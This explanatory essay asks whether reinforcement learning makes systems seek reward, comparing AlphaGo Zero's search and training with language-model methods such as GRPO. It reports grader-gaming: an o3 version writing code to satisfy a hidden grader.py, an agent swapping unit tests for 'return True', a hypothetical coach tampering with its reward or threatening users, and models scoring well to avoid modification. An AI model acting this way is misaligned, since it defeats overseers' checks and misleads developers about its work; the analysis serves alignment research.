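# Reward-seeking in game-playing and language-model reinforcement learning: why AlphaGo Zero is a poor guide to language models

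## Reward, policies and what counts as reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, some process gives the result a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. In 2017 DeepMind used it to train AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. AI companies now use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) distinguishes two uses in language models: training on human feedback, which brings a model's answers closer to what people prefer, and training on verifiable rewards, which improves skills such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

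Training makes both game-playing systems and language models good at getting high scores, but it may not make them aim at high scores. People on both sides of that question cite Go and chess engines. Some find it reassuring that nobody worries about a Go engine tampering with the scoring, while others point to how single-mindedly the engine plays to win. How far either observation applies to language models depends on what exactly training does to a network.

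### From reward to update

Training changes the *policy*, the network's rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen. An action is a move in Go and a token (a word or piece of one) in a language model. An *episode* runs from the start of a task to its finish, and a *rollout* is one complete sampled episode, such as a whole game or an answer with the reasoning before it. The *reward* is the number training assigns to an episode or an action, and the *grader* is the process that computes it. In Go, the grader is the rules of the game. For a language model, it may be a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) or a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like.

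The next step is the *update*. Suppose a model trained with GRPO, a common algorithm in language-model training, writes eight solutions to one coding problem. Three pass the tests and score 1, and five fail and score 0, so the average is 0.375. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.48, which gives each passing solution an "advantage" of about +1.3 and each failing one about −0.8. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes each rollout as then pushing the policy towards itself in proportion to its advantage. A rollout with a negative advantage pushes the policy away from itself.

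The training algorithm uses the reward in this calculation, outside the network, so the policy need never receive the reward as an input. The update changes the policy's weights, which makes it write slightly different code next time.

### What the term covers

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model during training, a scoring script during testing, or a monitor that watches the model after release, so a model can be reward-seeking even when nothing is updating its weights.

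Whether a model is reward-seeking depends on what it would do if its beliefs about the reward changed. A reward-seeking coding model that believes its reward depends on certain unit tests may go to great lengths to make them pass, but it would put the effort elsewhere if some cue convinced it that the tests no longer counted. A model that follows its developers' intentions would keep writing code that works. While the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two models produce the same outputs, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs about the grader and measure how much its behaviour changes. They found that this sensitivity tended to grow during the training of OpenAI's o3, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

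They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, so a claim that a model is a reward-seeker has to specify which inputs. The same model might follow rough rules for pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders on agentic tasks, which look more like its training.

A *terminal* reward-seeker treats the grader's approval as an end in itself, while an *instrumental* one pursues approval to protect some other objective, for instance by scoring well so that its developers see no reason to modify it. The definition covers both because they look the same under oversight. They behave differently once the grader can no longer affect anything the instrumental reward-seeker cares about, since it then has no reason to keep satisfying the grader. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* places reward-seeking in a wider family of misaligned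 motivations, called "fitness-seeking", that centre on performing well in training and evaluations.

A policy can earn a lot of reward without being reward-seeking. Alex Meinke (2026) gives the limiting case in *Physics of RL*: a policy that has memorised a lookup table of good actions for every training environment. For a small board game, the table would list a move for each position. If the moves are right, the table earns full reward, but it doesn't represent how the game is scored. If the scoring changed, the table would produce the same moves until new updates rewrote its rows.

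Reward hacking is a separate concept. It means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, and it requires no thought about the grader. It is also called specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) retells the story of a graduate student who used an evolutionary algorithm, which selects among many varied candidates, to produce a player of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. The program requested moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. Byrnes remarks that such programs "don't even know that the real world exists".

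A model can also be reward-seeking without reward hacking. For example, it might work out that its grader rewards honesty and give honest answers for that reason. Some cases are ambiguous. *Reward Function Design* mentions a coding agent that could get a high score by replacing the unit tests with a line that always returns "True". A policy might learn to do this through reinforcement alone or by reasoning about the tests, and the edited file would look the same either way.

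People disagree about how broadly to use the word "hacking". In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes objects to applying it to lies and cheating by released models, because a released model earns no reinforcement-learning reward. Training may have rewarded cheating, but someone would have to show that it did. Reward-seeking as defined above avoids this problem, because it concerns the model's beliefs about a grader and does not require an actual reward.

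Planning towards a goal is also distinct from reward-seeking. A planner predicts where its actions will lead and chooses those that lead to its goal, which could be a won game, a tidy room or a high mark from the grader. Only a planner whose goal is the high mark is reward-seeking. A policy can also respond to its grader without planning, for example by habitually formatting answers in a way it believes a checking script scores highly.

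### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) distinguishes what reward does to a policy from what the policy does. He argues that the common textbook description of a reinforcement-learning agent as trying to maximise reward confuses the two.

His first example is a person who goes for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as that it will be fun to see friends, that the shop is nearby, and that the slice in front of them is theirs. None of these thoughts is about reward. His second example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The press strengthens whatever computations produced the behaviour, and those concern trash and cans. If the robot later learns that the button changes its network, it still has no motive to seize the button, because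 training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. It may even have a motive to leave the button alone, because a robot that rewired itself to care about button presses would stop collecting trash.

Turner argues that training can select for policies that get high reward without producing policies that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness. In his more concrete example, an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so the training data do not distinguish between pursuing reward, the goal, or red objects.

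Some theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner thinks they don't apply to real agents. If they did, he says, a learning algorithm could force a person into drug addiction, because the high reward of a distant drug would raise the estimated value of the actions leading to it until the person went to get it. The guarantee doesn't hold for real agents because they don't try every action.

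It seems right that we can't infer that a system aims at reward just because training selects for reward. But the argument leaves room for reward-seeking, and Turner describes one way it could arise. If the diner had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" while eating, the brain would have strengthened that thought along with the rest, and over time the diner would act more and more for the sake of reward. Reward-seeking therefore depends heavily on whether thoughts about reward are present early in training. Turner asks why we should expect them any more than thoughts about the colour of the walls.

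It is hard to see a good answer for a network that starts from random weights. A language model is a harder case because, before any reinforcement learning, it is pretrained to predict huge amounts of text, some of which discusses tests, graders and reinforcement learning itself. Turner noted in 2022 that pretraining changes the starting point in a way he had not tried to analyse. He also noted that many different tasks might all strengthen reward-based thinking, while each task-specific habit is strengthened only by its own task. In 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan through a model of the world. Engines that plan by search are a possible exception.

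Turner also addresses a slightly different concept from Højmark and colleagues. Given a choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, his "reward optimizer" reliably chooses the reward. It need not represent reward explicitly, whereas the definition of reward-seeking used here requires an explicit representation.

Byrnes accepts that these algorithms do not optimise the reward function perfectly and denies that this is much comfort. If an AI gets reward whenever its supervisor smiles, he expects it to end up wanting smiles rather than wanting to be nice. The smile is an easier concept to learn, it comes closer in time to the reward, and it tracks the reward more exactly. That is an argument about what sits nearest to the reward, and a smile is still not the grader. (He also puts present-day language models outside his claim, on the grounds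 that they choose their actions mostly by imitating human text.)

### Planning, and where the grader sits

Meinke contrasts a policy that takes actions leading to high reward with one that thinks about the grading process and optimises for that. A commenter on *Physics of RL* replied that this conflates two questions, whether the agent plans ahead and whether it treats the grader as fixed or as a part of the world it can affect. The answers combine to give four cases, which the commenter illustrated with an AI health coach whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count.

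| | Grader is part of the world | Grader is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans ahead** | The coach carefully plots to take over its own reward signal and set it to the maximum | The coach carefully plots to force the user into endless exercise |
| **Does not plan ahead** | The coach tampers with its reward a little by chance, the reward reinforces this, and the habit grows | The coach stumbles on threats that make the user exercise, and reinforcement makes them routine |

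A Go engine provisionally belongs at the top right. It looks ahead through possible moves and replies, but only on the board, and no legal move changes how the game is scored. Without the search, when the network picks a move straight from the position, the engine belongs at the bottom right.

A language-model agent does not always belong in the same square. It often works in a sandbox, an isolated computer with files and tools, and the grader may be one of the files. Højmark and colleagues show an intermediate version of o3 that added unrelated text-processing code because a hidden file called grader.py checked for it. That agent reasoned ahead and treated the grader as something in its environment that it could learn about, although it did not alter the file. It seems closest to the top-left square. The same model may well belong in the bottom right when it answers a question about recipes.

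Neither column corresponds to reward-seeking. A model can believe it has no influence over its grader and still shape every answer to suit it, as a student writes for an examiner who cannot be bribed. The health coach at the bottom left tampers with its reward but does not need a concept of a grader to do so.

### Three conditions for training to produce it

Training can turn a policy into a reward-seeker only if the policy can represent the grader. Its inputs or earlier training must give it the concept of a process that scores its behaviour, and some way to guess what that process scores highly. The lookup table cannot represent a grader, so no amount of training will make it a reward-seeker.

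Behaviour directed at the grader must also turn up in rollouts. The updates described above raise or lower the probability of things the policy has actually done, so a pattern that never appears gets no direct reinforcement. Meinke makes this precise with a simple model that sorts every rollout into reward-seeking or not. The expected reward on a task is then

R = p·s + (1 − p)·ℓ

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking rollout, s is the average reward of such rollouts, and ℓ is the average reward of the others. The value of p before reinforcement learning begins is the *starting probability*. The difference s − ℓ is the *skill gap*.

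Finally, training must favour this behaviour over the alternatives. Suppose p is 0.01, s is 0.8 and ℓ is 0.5. The average reward is 0.503, so a reward-seeking rollout beats it by almost 0.3, and updates push p upwards. But ordinary skill also improves during training, and if ℓ rises to 0.8 while p is still small, updates stop favouring reward-seeking. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives some evidence that this style of reasoning works on real training runs, though for behaviour in general rather than reward-seeking specifically. Its forecasts of how behaviours change became more accurate when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its reward advantage. A related equation, with its constant fitted on a single run, predicted gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for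 measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. On Meinke's simple model, a policy may have the concept of a grader and sometimes reason about it, yet finish training with hardly more of that reasoning than it had at the start, because ordinary skill at the task became just as successful early in training.

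## How AlphaGo Zero learns and what its search aims at

AlphaGo Zero plans towards a high reward, so it is a natural case for asking whether planning alone amounts to reward-seeking. The program combines one neural network with a *tree search*, a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. The network guides the search, and the search supplies examples that train the network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes this loop in enough detail to trace where the reward enters it.

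### The network

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. White receives a few extra points (komi) for moving second.

The network receives the board as a stack of 17 grids of zeros and ones. Eight grids mark the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, eight mark the opponent's stones in the same positions, and the last shows which colour is to play. The history matters because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and the colour matters because of komi, the points White receives for moving second. The input contains nothing about training or how the game will be scored.

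The network computes two outputs from this input. The first, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, v, is the *value estimate*, a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the final result for the player about to move. If that player wins with probability q, the expected result is q·(+1) + (1 − q)·(−1) = 2q − 1, so a 75% chance of winning corresponds to a value of 0.5.

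### How the search picks a move

Before each move in self-play, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. For every move a in every position s along the way, the tree stores three numbers: P(s,a), the probability the network gave the move; N(s,a), how many simulations have gone through it; and Q(s,a), the average value of the positions those simulations reached. At each step the simulation takes the move with the highest

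Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = k · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

The sum runs over all moves b in that position, and k is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. Q is higher for moves that have led to good positions so far. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it. The program then carries the value back up the path, flipping its sign at each turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other, and updates the averages. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

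Here is a small invented example with three candidate moves and k = 1, after 16 simulations:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The square root of 16 is 4, so B's bonus is 0.3 × 4 / 5 = 0.24. B has the highest total, so it gets the next simulation. If that simulation reaches a position worth 0.40 to the player choosing the move, B's average rises from 0.30 to (4 × 0.30 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.32.

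If the averages stay near the values in the table, the visit counts after 100 simulations are roughly 20 for A, 77 for B and 3 for C. The program turns these counts into search probabilities, π, by raising each to the power 1/τ and dividing by the sum of the results. The "temperature" τ is 1 for the first 30 moves of a self-play game, which gives π = (0.20, 0.77, 0.03), and the program draws its move from those probabilities. Later in the game τ is close to zero, so the program plays the most visited move. Here the network alone would have ranked A first, but looking ahead put B first.

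### From finished games to updates

The program plays both sides of each training game. A game ends when both players pass, when one resigns, or after 722 moves. The winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1, and no earlier move earns anything. For each position, the program stores the board s, the search probabilities π and the final result z from the viewpoint of the player who was to move. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

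l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network gave the example position a value of 0.05 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.90. The update then raises the estimate for that position and similar ones.

The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. In the example, p = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and π = (0.20, 0.77, 0.03), which makes the term about 1.11. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.63 if p matched π. So the update makes B more likely and A and C less likely, and the next search from a similar position starts with a better guess. The third term, with c = 0.0001, penalises large weights to prevent overfitting to the games in the network's data.

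The reward appears only in the first term of the loss. The second term pulls the move probabilities towards the visit counts whether the player won or lost, so the network learns to copy the loser's searches as much as the winner's. In GRPO, by contrast, the reward sets the direction of the update. In AlphaGo Zero, the reward affects the move probabilities indirectly. Game results train the value estimate, which guides the search, and the search trains the probabilities. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search also uses that result directly.

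Each update uses 2,048 positions drawn from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the current best one, and it takes over the production of training games if it wins more than 55% of them. (The program also adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that it can try any move.)

### Scale and results

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights. The first run took about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had learned partly from human games and had beaten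 top professionals 60–0 online.

The team also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted 54% of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 49% for the self-play network from the three-day run. But the self-play program became the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero played far better with search than without it. After 40 days of training, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. That is about level with AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, which also used search. A gap of 200 Elo points gives the higher-rated player a 75% chance of winning. If the Elo formula holds over a gap as wide as this one, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full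 program.

### Go as a decision process

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards. Silver and colleagues treat Go as a variant called an alternating Markov game, because two players take turns and one's gain is the other's loss.

A state in Go, which both players see in full, consists of the arrangement of stones, the colour to play and enough history to rule out repetitions. A player can pass or play on any legal point, which gives at most 362 actions, and the program receives the list of legal moves in every position. Transitions are deterministic because a stone goes where the player puts it and the rules determine which stones come off the board. The search can therefore compute exactly which position follows any sequence of moves.

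AlphaGo Zero's reward is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The grader is a short function that counts the area each side controls in the final position, adds komi to White's total and compares the two scores. This function stays the same throughout training, and no move can change it or make it score a position incorrectly.

Resignation slightly complicates how games are scored. To save computing time, the program resigns when its search estimates a position's value to be below a threshold, and the opponent gets +1 without the board being counted. The program's own estimate therefore helps to determine the reward in those games, and a bad estimate could turn a winnable game into a recorded loss. To limit such errors, the designers disabled resignation in 10% of games and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a winnable game. The search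 tree does not include resignation as a move, so the search cannot plan to make an opponent resign by mistake.

### What AlphaZero and MuZero changed

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it differs from AlphaGo Zero. Chess allows draws, so the result can be −1, 0 or +1, and the value estimate predicts the expected result. AlphaGo Zero treated rotated and reflected Go positions as equivalent, but AlphaZero did not use these symmetries because chess pawns move only forward. AlphaZero also dropped the contest between new and old networks and continually updated a single network instead. Each search used 800 simulations.

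The chess version trained for nine hours on 44 million games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The shogi version beat the program Elmo in 90 games out of 100, and the Go version beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero in 60 out of 100. The team used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so each network still had one game and one grader. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

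AlphaZero looks ahead using a perfect simulator of the game's rules, which MuZero replaces with a model it learns. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three connected parts of this model. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and computes the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third computes move probabilities and a value estimate from a hidden state. The search within this model works much as it does in AlphaZero.

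MuZero's training adds an error term for predicted rewards to those for values and moves, and applies all three at each of five predicted steps ahead. The hidden state only has to support accurate predictions of moves, values and rewards, and need not correspond to the real board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games, where rewards arrive during play as points and the search had no exact simulator.

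### The dispute over planning

Turner's argument, that selecting for reward does not by itself produce a policy that pursues reward, applies most naturally to a network that acts without looking ahead. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, compares possible futures and plays toward the one with the highest expected reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner grants that AIXI, an idealised agent that plans over every possible future and needs unlimited computing power, would maximise reward, but he considers it irrelevant to real systems. When critics asked about tree search, he also agreed that a search that scores outcomes directly by reward does optimise reward.

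Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that this exception for systems that plan covers most of the cases people care about, since humans plan and he expects any highly capable AI to plan too. He counts AlphaZero as a clear example of a reward optimiser. With enough simulations, its search tree would reach the end of every line of play, and the true results would replace all of the network's guesses. On this view, the network is a cache that stores approximate answers to save search time, and a program that uses a cache is still computing the same thing.

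Turner disagreed about AlphaZero specifically. The numbers its search compares come mostly from a learned value estimate, and he does not think that training an estimate on reward and then searching with it makes the whole system optimise reward. He suggested it might be optimising something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. By 70 hours, it was playing long, balanced games, one of which ended in a win by half a point. The early habit of capturing presumably formed because captures and wins go together in weak play. Further training corrected the habit where capturing did not help it win.

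Gwern points to a related pattern in strong engines, which give up territory or pieces to make a win safer when ahead and take large risks when behind. Suppose one move leaves a 20-point lead with a 90% chance of winning, and another leaves a half-point lead with a 97% chance. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the moves are worth 0.80 and 0.94, so the search picks the second. A program that had learned to maximize territory would pick the first. This suggests that the search follows the reward closely, even where an obvious proxy favors a different move.

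It is harder to say how much of this comes from looking ahead. Turner said he would call a planning system reward-driven if most of its optimisation came from direct search, and he noted that AlphaZero was still extremely good without it. AlphaGo Zero's network matches AlphaGo Fan with no search at all, but search adds more than 2,000 Elo points. The network's own skill also came from copying earlier searches. Another participant in the exchange described programs of this kind as a loop between direct optimisation, which looks for a good answer afresh each time, and learned shortcuts that reproduce the answers past searches found. If that is right, there may be no clean way to separate what search contributes from what the network contributes.

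The value estimate also differs from the reward. From an opening position, with perhaps 200 moves left, 1,600 simulations will almost never reach the end of the game, so the search maximises a prediction of the reward. Gwern's limiting case, in which the search tree covers the whole game, is far beyond any computer. The predictions can also be badly wrong. KataGo, a strong open-source engine with a similar design, loses to opponents who steer it into positions it misjudges. Gwern responds that methods without search are even more vulnerable. That is a reason to prefer search, but the search still relies on an estimate that can be wrong. In ordinary Go play, the estimate is at least close to the reward, because it was trained on millions of games scored by a fixed grader, and the difference disappears as the end of the game comes within reach of the search.

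### Winning and reward as one number

Turner also lists winning as something the system might pursue instead of reward, but in Go the two are hard to distinguish. The rules produce the result z, which is +1 for a win. Training fits v to z, the search averages v and the results of finished games into Q, and the program follows Q. At every stage the same number is both the chance of winning (on a scale from −1 to +1) and the expected reward, so renaming the variable from "reward" to "win" throughout the code would not change the program's moves.

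Turner's test for a reward optimiser is whether it chooses the reward or the completed task. AlphaGo Zero also never faces this choice, because it can earn the +1 only by winning the game. So Gwern seems right that the search aims at the quantity that training uses as reward, but Turner can still say that this is no evidence of an attachment to the reward signal itself. Their disagreement about AlphaZero seems to be mostly about whether "optimising reward" should mean aiming at that quantity or being attached to the signal.

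Reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues define it, requires more than either, because it depends on beliefs about the grader. AlphaGo Zero has no beliefs about who or what is scoring the game. Its search contains the scoring rules and applies them to finished games, so one could argue that it represents its grader, but the rules are a fixed procedure that no evidence could change.

In the original experiments, the grader changed slightly between training and tournament play. During training and inside the search, AlphaGo Zero used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a method simple enough for a computer to apply to any position. The tournament games used Chinese rules. The two methods nearly always agree on a finished game, so the mismatch did little harm. But the program had no input indicating which rules applied, so it kept searching for wins under Tromp-Taylor scoring.

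If the organisers of a match announced that the player with less territory would win, AlphaGo Zero would play as usual and lose. If an engineer instead reversed the scoring inside the search code, play would change immediately near the end of the game, where simulations reach finished positions. In the opening, the search would still rely on the old value estimates, which favour ordinary wins, until new training games corrected them. A reward-seeker would find out what the grader now rewards and adapt to it, but AlphaGo Zero does not do this in either case.

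MuZero is a slightly harder case because it learns to predict reward as a separate output. This output predicts the final result in board games and points in Atari. In both, it assigns a number to an action in a situation without representing any process that determines the number. If the scoring changed, MuZero's predictions would stay the same until it had trained on games played under the new scoring.

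Gwern's second argument, which does not depend on engines, is that model-free training, the kind Turner's essay covers, can itself produce a network that tracks reward. He gives the example of a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pick the left lever, and if the rewards swap, it keeps picking left until further training slowly changes its choice. He contrasts this with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, receives its past rewards as input, and is trained with the same algorithm while the rewards swap from time to time. After a swap, this network picks the wrong lever a few times and then switches, even with its weights frozen. The training algorithm does no planning, but it produces a network that infers from the rewards it has received which action is currently rewarded.

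This recurrent network is a far weaker planner than AlphaGo Zero, but it is closer to a reward-seeker in one respect, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the reward. It could learn about the reward because its input contained information about the payoffs and the payoffs varied during training, neither of which is true when a Go engine is trained.

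## How language-model training differs as a decision process

Language models often meet both of those conditions. Their prompts usually contain a clue about how the grader will score an answer, and the scoring varies from one training task to the next. Text generation is easier to compare with Go when both are described in terms of states, actions, transitions and rewards.

### Text as a sequence of moves

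*From r to Q* (2024) gives the usual token-level description. The state is the prompt plus every token the model has produced so far. An action is one token from the model's vocabulary, and the transition appends that token to the text. If the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the model has written "17 × 6 =", the next action might be "102", which is appended to form the new state. There is no opponent, and the transition is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy, which samples each token from a probability distribution.

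The same process can also be treated as a single step, with the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action. *CPGD* (2025) calls the two versions the token-level and the response-level decision process. The one-step version is a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which a learner sees some context, chooses one of many actions and receives a reward. *REBEL* (2024) explains that treating a long answer as one action loses nothing, because the transitions are deterministic and the sequence of tokens therefore fixes every state along the way. But the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the length of the answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible answers of a thousand tokens.

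The two versions also lead to the same update when the reward comes only at the end. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per token, so making an answer more likely means making its tokens more likely, each given the text before it. The versions stop being equivalent when training scores intermediate steps, or when something other than the model adds text partway through.

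### Rewards that a program can check

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the grader is a program that checks the answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest form for mathematics, in which a verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored one and returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 if not. The reasoning before the final answer receives no separate reward.

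A language model often receives a single reward at the end of its answer, much as a Go player receives one after a couple of hundred moves. In both cases, training has to determine which earlier actions deserve credit. AlphaGo Zero uses its value estimate and search for this. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that a reward model usually scores only the last token of an answer, which makes it hard to train a value estimate that is accurate at every token. One alternative is *process supervision*, in which a second model scores each reasoning step and each token gets credit for the steps that end at or after it.

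### Tools and things the model cannot see

A model that only writes text can see its whole state, since the state is the text, but a model that uses tools cannot. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes agent training as a *partially observed* Markov decision process (POMDP). The state includes everything in the environment that bears on the task, and the model observes only part of it. The model's actions include ordinary text and tool calls, which either fetch information or change the environment.

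Suppose an agent must fix a bug in a folder of 300 files. It opens two files, edits one and runs the tests. The state also includes the 298 files it has not opened, the condition of any server the code contacts, and any further tests the designers keep outside the folder. Each command's output enters the model's context as text the model did not choose. The same command may give a different result tomorrow, for instance because a web page has changed.

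In Zhang and colleagues' formal version, the agent receives a reward for finishing, possibly small rewards for progress, and zero otherwise. A Go player sees the full position, but a language-model agent must act to find out what state it is in, and it may be unable to see the grader.

### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of the probability of the answer times its reward. Nobody can compute this sum, but its slope with respect to the network's weights θ has a form that a few samples can estimate:

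∇J = E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer y more likely, and E is the average over answers that the policy itself produces. Each sampled answer therefore moves the weights in the direction that makes that answer more likely, in proportion to its reward. The formula uses only the number that the grader returns, so the grader can be a program, a person or another network. AlphaGo Zero's search, by contrast, needs the rules of Go in a form it can apply to any finished position.

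In practice, training subtracts a baseline b from the reward. The probabilities of all answers always add up to one, so a push of equal strength on every answer cancels out on average. The baseline therefore leaves the expected direction unchanged, but it can make the estimate much less noisy. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), for years the standard algorithm for language models, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward and is often as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which removes the second network. Its baseline is the average reward in a group of answers to the same question, so the advantage of answer i is:

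Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

For four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25. The average squared distance from the mean is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625) / 4 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

This calculation uses the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of the squared distances by the group size. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which would give 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, the group size and the variety of rewards in the group among the things that affect how informative the estimate is.

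If all four answers had passed, or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. But when only a few answers in a large group differ from the rest, those few get large advantages, positive or negative. When a fraction p of the group passes, each passing answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. If 32 of them pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of 1, but if only one passes, it gets 7.9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias, in which dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never answers correctly. This matters for reward-seeking because a rare line of reasoning that succeeds where everything else fails is reinforced very strongly.

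GRPO also limits how far the policy can move in two ways. Clipping means that once an update has raised the probability of a well-rewarded token by more than a set fraction, say from 0.10 to 0.12, raising it further brings no additional gain in that round. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy. With these limits, training on about 144,000 mathematics questions raised the score of DeepSeek's model on the competition benchmark MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%.

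When the only reward comes at the end, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a successful answer contains the thought "the hidden tests probably include an empty list", the update strengthens that thought along with the code, whether or not it helped. Over many groups, a useless remark will turn up about as often in failures as in successes, so the updates to it roughly cancel. A thought that helps satisfy the grader will turn up more often in successes, so training strengthens it overall.

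A language model may write longer answers as training goes on because of how the update is calculated, even if it has no belief that its grader likes long answers. The original GRPO formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, which *Klear-Reasoner* presents as a way to treat long and short answers fairly. But this also spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer over more tokens, so each token is discouraged less. *OR Else* credits Dr. GRPO, a later variant, with identifying and correcting a bias towards longer responses in the objective.

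### One grader or many

The most important difference from Go for reward-seeking is in the graders. AlphaGo Zero's training games all have the same grader, and its search already contains the scoring rules, so more information about the grader would not help it win. A language model's training tasks have many different graders, and the prompt rarely describes them in full.

In a simplified example, half of a set of coding tasks have graders that reward code for catching errors and continuing with a fallback value, while the other half reward code that stops with an error message. The instructions don't indicate which grader applies. A policy that catches errors with probability q earns 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) on average, which is 0.5 whether it catches errors always, never or some of the time.

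Now suppose the files contain a cue, such as the style of the existing code, that points to the rewarded behaviour 90% of the time. A policy that follows the cue earns an average reward of 0.9 per task, which is 0.4 more than it could earn without the cue. Knowing the grader for certain would add 0.5 instead.

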